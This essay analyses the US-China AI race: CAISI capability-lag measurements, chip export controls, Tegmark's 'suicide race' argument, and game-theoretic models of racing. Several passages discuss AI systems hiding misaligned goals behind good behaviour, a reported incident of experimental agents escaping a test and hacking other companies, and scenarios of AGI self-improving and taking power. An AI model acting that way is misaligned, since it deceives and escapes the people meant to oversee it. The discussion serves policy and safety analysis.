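The most detailed public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, meaning that an American company had released a similarly capable model about eight months earlier.

CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solves. The probability that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and is 50% when they are equal. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The American model would solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where the Chinese model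 would solve half.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 look much closer, about two months behind. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some private ones, whose answers a company could not have used to train its model. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did almost equally well on several public science and mathematics tests. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

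In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag for another Chinese model.

| Chinese model and release | Who compared it | American model of similar ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, overall | CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
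| GLM-5.2, June 2026, hacking only | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |

CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competitors, and according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, the White House's AI Action Plan told it to evaluate Chinese models. Its results are broadly in line with those of Epoch AI, a private research group, which put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. In late 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to eight months between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but this is not the same as the gap between Chinese and American models. Anthropic itself estimates only that American systems are "at least several months ahead".

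None of these figures comes close to 12 months, let alone 24. CAISI measured the shortest lag in hacking, the field where a lead could be put to military use soonest. Even there, it found GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest American models. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected partners, earned 57%.

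A lag in months can also understate the difference in ability. If models improve twice as fast, a country that stays six months behind the coalition is twice as far behind in what its models can do. An intelligence explosion would make that gap extreme even if the lag in months stayed the same. But the American compute advantage has not yet produced the longer lead that Anthropic predicts, which the company blames on Chinese companies getting around export controls.

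### How does a lead shrink?

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar replies. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the research, the data and the failed experiments, so the copy costs much less. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to Chinese companies distilling American models without permission, and says they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to avoid detection.

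Distillation lets a follower stay close to the leader without catching up, since the copy usually learns what the original can already do. It also needs compute, so Anthropic expects stricter chip controls to hinder it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests, which distillation alone would not obviously explain. If Chinese engineers have become good at getting more from less compute, stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

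Developers who release open weights deliberately shorten the lead, because anyone, including a rival government, can study, adapt and build on a published model. Altman wanted developers in coalition countries to have easy access to open models, and China's companies would get the same access. Now the sharing is mostly from Chinese companies to developers in the coalition. In December 2024, Zelikow and colleagues were already calling the belief in a big American lead "too complacent", partly because a model from the Chinese company Tencent had beaten the best one Meta had published.

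Chinese open-weight models also weaken Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition, because a government that can download a model six months behind the frontier will give up much less for a better one. The offer would regain its value if the lead grew, or if the most useful abilities appeared only in the newest models. Anthropic notes that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models to themselves, which would also help the coalition.

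Chinese companies obtain the compute that American law denies them by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites. The rented chips never entered China, and until November 2026 American export controls largely did not cover such rentals because they applied to the sale of chips, not to access over the internet.

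### What have governments done?

Export controls are the part of Amodei's plan that governments adopted earliest and most fully. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump loosened these controls, saying that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many H200s as it sold for use in the United States, each chip had to pass independent testing, and the US government collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, and the US government never allowed the sale of the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

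Amodei's plan would have blocked these sales. The Commerce Department defended them, saying controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

Beijing itself did much to keep Nvidia's H200 chips out of mainland China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. China let in the first chips in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, and several of China's biggest internet companies had received only about 10,000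 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the three months to late October, then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In the short run, that choice has protected the American lead better than Washington's own policy has. It also guarantees Chinese chipmakers the customers they need to improve, which could shorten the lead later.

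Washington tightened the controls again in November 2026, when the Commerce Department closed the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). An OpenAI data centre in Texas was running an estimated 100,000 newer chips by the end of 2025, so no Chinese company could train a frontier model within the limit. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

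This is close to what Anthropic asked for in May, but it may not last. The Commerce Department had told companies that its controls did not cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The House passed such a bill in January by 369 to 22, but the Senate had not acted on it by May. A company could therefore argue in court that the department lacks the power to make the rule. China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

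If the rule survives and the department enforces it, it will test Anthropic's explanation of why Chinese models have kept up. If that explanation is right, Chinese companies should fall further behind during 2027. If they stay six to eight months behind, efficient engineering or Chinese chips probably matter more than Anthropic believes, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would be much harder to get.

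The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has three parts: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. It comes closest to Altman's article. It calls for quicker permits for data centres and power plants, encourages open-weight models, and promotes the export of complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies and partners. It also recommends stricter enforcement of chip controls, which Amodei would welcome, but five months later the White House approved the H200 sales. Its proposals to protect American AI companies from spies address Aschenbrenner's concerns about theft. The plan offers China no bargain and does not ask the countries that buy American AI to support democracy, so it leaves out most of the second half of Amodei's strategy.

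The US State Department launched **Pax Silica**, a supply-chain pact, in December 2025. Its members promise to cooperate on the materials and industries that AI needs, from critical minerals and energy to chipmaking and data centres, and to reduce their dependence on suppliers that might cut them off. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the declaration with the United States at the start. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, neither a democracy, joined in January 2026, and India followed in February.

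The pact is the closest thing so far to Amodei's first step, in which the coalition secures its supply chain. Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important places in that chain, took part in the launch but did not sign. The declaration is also non-binding, so it cannot by itself stop a member from selling to China.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would go further than Pax Silica and build a coalition of democracies that shares power supplies, capital and safety research. They think the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone, because its grid connections are too slow and many foreign customers will want data centres nearby. Their figures show how hard it would be to keep such a coalition both democratic and fast. A large data centre takes about 22 months to start running in the United Arab Emirates, before any delay from the war in Iran, and about 42 months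 in Germany. They would close that gap by speeding up permits and grid connections in democracies, and they say the coalition only needs to pull ahead of its rivals, not to build faster overall.

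## Why does Max Tegmark call it a suicide race?

Suppose the coalition did win the lead it wants. Tegmark argues that it would gain nothing, because nobody would control the machine at the end of the race. He makes the case in *The Hopium Wars*, whose title joins "hope" and "opium" to describe a contest that runs on delusion. He does not number his steps, but they come to four premises and a conclusion:

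1. If the democracies pursue the entente strategy, China will race too.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety to try to win.
3. AGI will probably arrive before anyone works out how to align or control it.
4. An AGI that nobody controls will take power from every existing government.
5. The side that wins the race will therefore lose, along with everyone else.

All four premises are forecasts, but much of the claim that AGI will arrive before control can be checked today, by asking whether anybody has a working method for controlling a system smarter than its makers. Tegmark's conclusion that the race is suicidal depends mainly on this claim. If China stayed out and one careful American company built AGI before it knew how to control it, the US government would still lose power. If both countries raced recklessly but somebody found a reliable method of control in time, the winner would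 come out ahead, and the contest would be a dangerous arms race rather than a suicide race. The forecasts about China and about cutting corners explain only why the entente strategy would make things worse.

### Racing and cutting corners

Tegmark gives little support for these two forecasts. He writes that the West's pursuit of the strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will pursue it too, and that the rivalry virtually guarantees careless work, then turns to the problem of control. One reader asked whether China would hold back if the West did, and Tegmark's essay doesn't settle that question.

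An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains more fully how governments that understood the danger might still act carelessly. In a normal market, nobody builds a product with a 50% chance of exploding. But if the first country to get AGI won everything, each government might launch an unfinished system to stop a rival from launching first. The article calls this the "suicide region".

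As evidence of corner-cutting, Tegmark said in 2024 that the leading companies spent far less on control than on capability, and that members of their safety teams were resigning and complaining about it. There is better evidence now. In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The panel behind the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index found that companies had quietly abandoned such promises, according to *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (2026). The index is not a neutral source, because Tegmark leads its publisher, the Future of Life Institute.

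These companies compete with one another as well as with China. Tegmark told the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera* that the heads of the American AI companies see the danger but do not trust each other enough to stop, according to Newsbomb's Greek report on the interview, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου*. If he is right, much of the corner-cutting would continue even if Washington gave up the entente strategy. But in September 2026 Altman told employees that OpenAI was thinking of slowing its most advanced work and hoped others would do the same, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. The pressure to cut corners is real, but "virtually guarantees" is too strong.

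### Why control might come too late

Tegmark first argues that AGI could be close. Ten years before he wrote, most researchers thought that anything like GPT-4 was decades away. By October 2024, the forecast on the site Metaculus was that a weak form of AGI would arrive in 2027. By July 2026, that forecast had slipped to August 2028. In an interview that month, Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark described a paper he co-wrote that scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. He says the exact date does not matter, because his argument requires only that AGI arrive before we can control it.

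He thinks building such a machine has turned out to be easier than controlling it. Engineers have made machines that reason without first understanding the brain, just as they made aeroplanes without first making a mechanical bird. Control has proved harder than many researchers expected. One approach is to constrain a system smarter than its makers, for example by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program will stay within stated limits. The other is to align its goals so that it needs no constraint, but those goals would have to stay intact while the system rewrote itself from roughly human ability to something far beyond it.

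Tegmark doubts that either approach will be ready, for several reasons. He compares the companies' narrow kind of alignment, which only stops a model from saying bad things, to teaching a Nazi never to reveal his views, which might only make him a better liar. Trainers reward the behavior they can see, and a model with the right goals can behave exactly like one that hides the wrong goals. Researchers also can't yet measure a language model's goals, or even define them properly. Developers train such a model to predict the next word, but to do that well it has to imitate the aims of the many people who wrote its training text.

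Tegmark also expected the first AGI to be a system of many parts. The most capable systems in 2024 already combined a language model with long-term memory, databases and tools for running code, and a single answer might come from many calls to several models. A company could therefore train a well-behaved model and still end up with a badly behaved system. Tegmark thought research on controlling such systems was too primitive to count as a coherent field. One reader thought that having separate parts might make control easier, since a monitor could inspect every instruction the model sent to its tools and everything it wrote to memory. The reader expected this monitoring to control an AGI but probably not a superintelligence.

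Tegmark's last reason is that nobody has a plan for aligning or controlling an AGI of this kind. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish one. If a company claimed to have a secret plan, he would call it a liar, because a company that lost the race would much prefer the winner's AGI to be under control. But a company that expected to win might keep its method secret as a commercial advantage, however foolish that would be. Readers also pointed to existing proposals, including *The Checklist* and *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. These are sketches, but they leave a narrower gap than his challenge suggests. Nobody had offered a plan with a calculated probability of failure.

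### From a loss of control to a loss of power

Tegmark cites Alan Turing, the mathematician who founded much of computer science, to support the claim that uncontrolled AGI would overthrow governments. In 1951 Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities quickly and wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control." Tegmark thinks this sounds like hyperbole only to people who picture AI as another technology like the steam engine. If AI is more like a new and smarter species, he argues, it will take over unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited AI researchers, who have all argued that people could lose control of AI.

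Tegmark's argument has a gap, because he defines AGI as only matching human ability. A human-level system that escaped might do as much damage as a gang of skilled hackers, which governments survive. His argument requires the system to become far more capable after it escapes. He made that step explicit a month after the essay, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024), his response to the congressional commission that wanted a national AGI programme. He wrote that a system better than people at general problem-solving would by definition be better at AI research, and so could improve and copy itself at a "terrifying rate". He added that competitors would have every incentive to hand decisions to the AI, so it could gain power without any rebellion.

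By definition, such a system could do AI research, but the definition leaves open how fast that research would go. Amodei's point about slow experiments and scarce data applies here too, and if he is right, people would have more time to notice trouble and act.

The conclusion also assumes that people would mind being replaced by AI. Tegmark acknowledges a small school of thinkers who would not. He quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton asking why the smartest should not become powerful, and replies that most of humanity would vote against its own replacement. The assumption seems safe, and no government pursuing the entente strategy rejects it.

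### Do the strategy's authors accept the danger?

Tegmark says the strategy's proponents share his fear and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control". This is accurate for Aschenbrenner. In a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem that could end in catastrophe, though he is optimistic about solving it.

Amodei agrees with Tegmark that humans could lose control of AI, although his 2024 essay sets that risk aside. He and Altman both signed a 2023 statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, and Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?* reported that Amodei acknowledged that possibility again in September 2026. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape control while urging the United States to stay ahead in it. Bauschard also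 asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, which strengthens Tegmark's case.

Tegmark's description fits the people who proposed the strategy much better than it fits the government they hope to persuade. In September 2026, President Trump, who would have to carry out the strategy, was asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said, "No, I don't have any," according to Business Standard.

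"Merely" may also understate the disagreement. A reader called Noosphere89 suggested that Amodei simply fears permanent dictatorship more than Tegmark does. Noosphere89 put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25% and guessed that he gives permanent authoritarian rule 50 to 75% if nobody intervenes. Another reader replied that the two fears are connected:

P(dictatorship) = P(dictatorship, if people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

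Suppose two people agree that dictatorship has a 60% chance of becoming permanent if humans keep control of AI. If one is 90% sure that humans will keep control, that person's overall estimate of permanent dictatorship is 54%. If the other gives control a 10% chance, the estimate is 6%. The whole difference comes from their forecasts about control, even though they seem to disagree about China. These figures are illustrative, but the second person resembles Tegmark. According to *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up*, he and three students proposed a "Compton constant" in 2025, the probability that a future superintelligence escapes human control, and he put it above 90%.

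### "Not clearly a suicide race"

Other people who fear AI give much lower figures than Tegmark. Hinton, whom Tegmark cites in support, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, Common Dreams reports. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. Extinction is a narrower outcome than loss of control, so these figures are not directly inconsistent with Tegmark's. But if the chance of disaster were about 15%, the race would be closer to Russian roulette than to suicide, and whether it was rational to join would depend on what a participant expected to suffer by staying out.

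One reader of *The Hopium Wars*, who works full time on alignment, objected that "it's not clearly a suicide race" because there are decent plans for aligning systems built around language models. Designers could make such a system stop before any action with major consequences, predict the results, and compare them with its instructions and a written code of ethics. They could also repeatedly prompt the underlying model with its task and its role as a cautious assistant. The reader conceded that such a plan is only the start of a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe), and that a sane world would forbid launching an AGI before testing it in isolation.

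Tegmark did not answer that comment, but he had already given a relevant reply to Noosphere89, who had proposed training a system on many examples of human values before it became clever enough to fool its trainers. Tegmark replied that the plan contained no proofs "or even quantitative risk bounds", meaning justified upper limits on the probability of failure. Regulators require such limits for much less dangerous machines. His essay puts the failure rate for approved jet engines below 0.0001% an hour, or one in a million. He said it would be crazy to launch AGI without a comparable figure, particularly since an AGI might search for weaknesses in its own safeguards. He added that talented researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, had worked for years on keeping a self-improving system aligned and had not finished.

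Noosphere89 replied that MIRI had chosen unpromising methods, so its failure was weak evidence about anyone else's chances. They also thought proof was unnecessary if developers combined several imperfect safeguards so that one caught what another missed. Another reader doubted that the comparison with aircraft worked. Manufacturers can run engines for millions of hours and count the failures, but nobody can test an AI system that way if its first serious failure might leave no chance to try again. Tegmark's standard may therefore be impossible to meet for a long time. He would probably accept that, since he thinks humanity can wait decades for AGI and use controllable "tool AI" in the meantime.

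His reply is a good argument about who should carry the burden of proof, but it does not show that the race is suicidal. A company that cannot state its risk of disaster should not take that risk on everyone's behalf, though the risk could still turn out to be small. The same evidence supports a rule against launching AGI much better than it supports a prediction that even the winner of the race will lose.

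Tegmark also treats building AGI and releasing it as nearly the same event. One reader pointed out that a government might want an AGI only to study it in a sealed laboratory. Convincing that government of the danger could make it race harder, because it would want to know what its enemy was about to have. Tegmark would also have to persuade the government that the system would escape.

### What has Tegmark said since?

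In November 2024, Tegmark told the audience at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control to this future machine species". Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024) also reports that he expected the US and Chinese governments to step in with safety standards before the race reached that point.

On 22 October 2025, Tegmark posted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on LessWrong. It describes a Camp A that considers superintelligence inevitable and wants its own company or country to get there first, while trying to race safely, and a Camp B that wants nobody to race. The post accompanied a public statement that his institute had organised, and he hoped the statement would make this division visible. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) reproduces the text, which calls for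 a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the American frontier AI companies to sign, and none did. Two prominent Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, supported the statement, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on China.

The post widened the case in two ways. It made superintelligence the goal of the race instead of AGI, which the essay had used. This fits the argument better because superintelligence is what could plausibly overpower a state. The post also listed "1984" and "disempowerment" beside uncontrollability and extinction as reasons not to race. Someone who thinks the winner *would* keep control and use it to rule everyone else can therefore join Camp B without accepting the premise that makes the race suicidal.

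Several readers objected to being sorted this way. One supported global coordination but thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own, a position that fits neither camp. Another, apparently an OpenAI employee, refused to sign because superintelligence has no agreed definition and a ban might push the work into secrecy. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a separate reply on the same forum, called the division counterproductive.

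In July 2026 Tegmark reversed Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins. He told Democracy Now! that whoever builds superintelligence first "will lose and take the rest of the world with them", and compared people to the animals in a zoo, which do not run the zoo. As evidence, he cited an incident OpenAI had just disclosed, in which experimental agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tegmark called this a "canary in the coal mine" but accepted that it had not done enormous harm. The incident shows that a frontier company can lose control of a system for days. It does not establish whether a more capable system could keep humans from regaining control.

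By the autumn Tegmark was using "loss of control" more loosely. Newsbomb reported that he told *Corriere della Sera* it had already happened. His explanation was mostly about the companies, which he described as trapped in a Greek tragedy where each understands the curse but cannot break it. That is a loss of control over a market, whereas the loss of control in his 2024 essay ends with machines replacing governments. Treating the two as the same makes his forecast look more confirmed than it is.

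In another interview, which InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) summarised in October, Tegmark explained how machines could harm people without hating them. People keep horses because they are useful or pleasant, and kill ants that get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres and the residents resisted, the robots might treat them as an obstacle and justify harming them as self-defence.

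### A stronger premise, the same conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, reached the same conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) explains that they mean "dies" literally. Their claim applies if the builders use methods and knowledge like today's.

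Their reasoning starts from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, without understanding what the numbers do, so the authors say that people *grow* these systems. Training rewards behaviour, and the goals it produces may differ from the ones the designers intended. Evolution, for example, favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants now enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. A superintelligence whose goals had drifted in this way would have no particular reason to keep people alive and would have uses for the resources they depend on. Its makers could practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and their methods would have to work the first time on one that was strong enough.

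One reader who replied to Tegmark's post on the two camps disputed that last step, arguing that researchers could learn a great deal from systems just short of superintelligence and that the authors had too little evidence that goals drift so far. The book's case depends heavily on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to superintelligent ones, and none exist to test them on.

Tegmark's claim is more modest than Yudkowsky and Soares's. He calls it highly unlikely that anyone will solve control in time "if we simply continue" at the present pace, which leaves open the possibility that a slower pace would allow enough time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a single cautious laboratory with no rivals and a ten-year lead would kill everyone if it built superintelligence with today's methods. Their argument therefore does not depend on China racing or companies cutting corners, but it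 fails if superintelligent machines take over and leave people alive. Tegmark's would still hold in that case, because it requires only that the winner of the race lose power.

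## When is it rational to race toward something that may escape control?

Tegmark compares a world in which the United States and China both race with one in which neither does, but each government decides only for itself. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* objected on these grounds that if the United States is confident China will pursue AGI regardless, it may do best to race "even if AGI takeover is highly likely". An uncontrolled AGI built in Beijing would harm Americans as much as one built in California. Holding back would not protect them, whereas racing would at least give them a chance to build AGI first and keep it under control.

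The reader added that Tegmark's essay did little to answer two questions: how likely AGI is to take over, and how likely China is to race if America does not. A small model shows how much the case for racing depends on each.

### An illustrative model

The numbers below only illustrate how the best choice changes when a belief changes; they are not estimates. The coalition decides whether to race or hold back, and each outcome's value is relative to a world in which nobody builds AGI, which counts as 0.

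| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Benefit to the coalition of winning and keeping control | 10 |
| D | Harm to the coalition if the rival wins and keeps control | 50 |
| L | Harm if anyone loses control | 100 |
| q | Chance that the coalition wins a race | 0.7 |
| p | Chance of losing control if both race | 0.3 |
| s | Chance of losing control if one side races alone | 0.3 |
| r | Chance that the rival races if the coalition holds back | varies |

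The model follows Tegmark in assuming that if the coalition races, the rival will too. The two choices are then worth:

Racing = −pL + (1 − p)[qW − (1 − q)D]

Holding back = −r[sL + (1 − s)D]

If the coalition races, its 30% chance of losing control contributes −30 to its expected payoff. If it keeps control, it has a 70% chance of winning, with a payoff of 10, and a 30% chance of a payoff of −50, which averages −8. The chance of keeping control is 70%, so this adds −5.6, and the expected payoff of racing is −35.6. If both sides hold back, the coalition's payoff is 0. If only the rival races, it has a 30% chance of losing control and a 70% chance of winning, which gives the coalition an expected payoff of −65. The expected payoff of holding back is therefore −65r, where r is the probability that the rival races.

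Racing and holding back are equally good for a coalition when r, the probability that its rival races anyway, is about 0.55. The coalition should race if it thinks r is higher than that and hold back if it thinks r is lower.

If p and s are both 0.9, racing is worth −90.8 points and holding back −95r, so the coalition should race only if it is at least about 96% sure that the rival will. The objection still holds, since a coalition certain that the rival will race would do slightly better by racing too. But it would gain only 4.2 points, and almost any doubt about the rival would make holding back the better choice. When p reaches 1, racing loses the full 100 points, and holding back can never lose more as long as a rival's victory is no worse than losing control.

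The table gives the value of r above which racing is better, for different beliefs about the other two numbers, with s set equal to p.

| Chance of losing control | Rival's victory mild (D = 20) | Rival's victory bad (D = 50) | As bad as losing control (D = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 44% | 38% | 35% |
| 30% | 67% | 55% | 46% |
| 60% | 88% | 79% | 69% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

The answer is more sensitive to the chance of losing control than to the harm of a Chinese victory. Even if the coalition were certain to win (q = 1) and the other numbers kept their initial values, it should hold back unless the rival was at least 35% likely to race.

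The objection also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two hurried rivals are more likely to lose control than one country working alone, holding back makes everyone safer even when the rival goes ahead. With p at 0.9, the coalition does better by holding back from a rival that is certain to race if the rival's own chance of losing control is below about 82%. With p at 0.3, the coalition does better by racing however safe the rival is, because even a perfectly safe Chinese victory is a loss of 50, which is more than the expected loss from racing.

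### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

So far r has been a fixed fact about China. But Chinese leaders face the same choice and have to guess what Washington will do. Suppose that the two sides are equal (q = 0.5), that they choose at the same time, and that a country racing alone can afford a little more care (p = 0.3, s = 0.2). Each side's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
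| **Hold back** | 0 | −60 |
| **Race** | −12 | −44 |

Each country does best by matching its rival. If the rival races, racing yields −44 and holding back yields −60. If the rival holds back, racing brings a 20% chance of disaster for a modest prize, so holding back is better. It is therefore stable for both to race or for neither to, since a country that changed course alone would do worse.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so he has reason to chase a passing hare only if he suspects that the others will. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below about 43%.

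The game changes if racing alone is safe enough, meaning that s is below W/(W + L), or about 9%. If s is 5%, a country that races while its rival holds back can expect to gain 4.5, and one that holds back while its rival races can expect to lose 52.5. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, yet both countries would still be better off if neither raced (0 each) than if both did (−44 each).

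In a prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both betray, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. The familiar argument "if we don't build it, they will" has this structure, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post whose title denies that the race itself does.

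The two games need different remedies. In a stag hunt, each government needs only good reason to believe that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is still the better choice when the other side holds back, so an agreement lasts only if cheating is penalized. Optimism about alignment makes cooperation harder, because people who think one careful country could build AGI at low risk face the prisoner's dilemma. Ambition also makes it harder, because if a government valued global dominance at 100 instead of 10, the level of risk below which it faces a prisoner's dilemma would rise from 9% to 50%.

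Tegmark has a different game in mind from these two. He wrote that the United States and China would each hold back alone, out of self-interest, because neither government gains by letting one of its companies build something that would remove it from power. He blamed their failure to do so on leaders who had not yet understood the payoffs. His claim holds, and neither government needs to trust the other, if racing together is much more dangerous than racing alone. With p at 0.9 and s at 0.7, for example, holding back against a racing rival leads to a loss of 85, and joining the race leads to a loss of 92.

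His readers disagreed about whether governments would see it that way. One thought that the two countries would pause if and only if each could confirm that the other had. Another asked why that condition was necessary, since a government that expected to die would stop whatever its rival did. A third objected that some leaders would risk losing control to prevent the other side from taking over, and that either country could regulate consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. This reader thought Tegmark's plan needed either trust between the two governments or common knowledge that AGI would very probably be uncontrollable. The model supports this view. At a 30% risk, the governments need assurance about each other, and assurance becomes unnecessary only if disaster is nearly certain or the difference between p and s is large.

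### How rivalry erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, contains the best-known formal model of an AI race and predates the entente strategy. It assumes that every team races and examines how careful each would be. Each team has a capability level and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and the chance that this AI is safe equals that team's safety level.

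A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 in a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets something in between, depending on its enmity, which is how much it dislikes that team. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Their formulas cover a race in which skipping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the weakest possible capability to the strongest. If two bitter enemies know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two enemies halve their enmity, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

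In this example, the chance of disaster rises to two thirds if the two enemies can see each other's capability, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. If the model is right, published comparisons of American and Chinese systems, such as CAISI's, might add a little to the danger. But when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, teams that can see everyone's capability may be safer than teams that know only their own.

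Armstrong and colleagues' model supports Tegmark's forecast that racers will cut corners, but makes it depend on how hostile the racers are and how much speed they gain by being careless. The model can't be used to decide whether a government should enter the race, because no team in it can stay out. It also caps enmity, its measure of hostility, at 1, so a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster.

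### What the prize is worth

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models the decision to speed up. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller positive amount, B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

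The outcome depends on whether c exceeds the expected gain from accelerating. Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The expected gain is then 20, which is 25% of the 80-point difference between first and second. If c is less than 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is more than 20, they are in a coordination game, such as the stag hunt, where both being cautious and both accelerating are stable outcomes.

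Despite the title, then, Abraham and colleagues do not find that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. Two of their assumptions favour racing. They assume that AGI will certainly arrive, so caution means building it slowly rather than not building it. They also assume that the harm, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once a rival has accelerated, joining in adds no harm and is always the better choice. They acknowledge that the game would change if c were larger when both accelerated.

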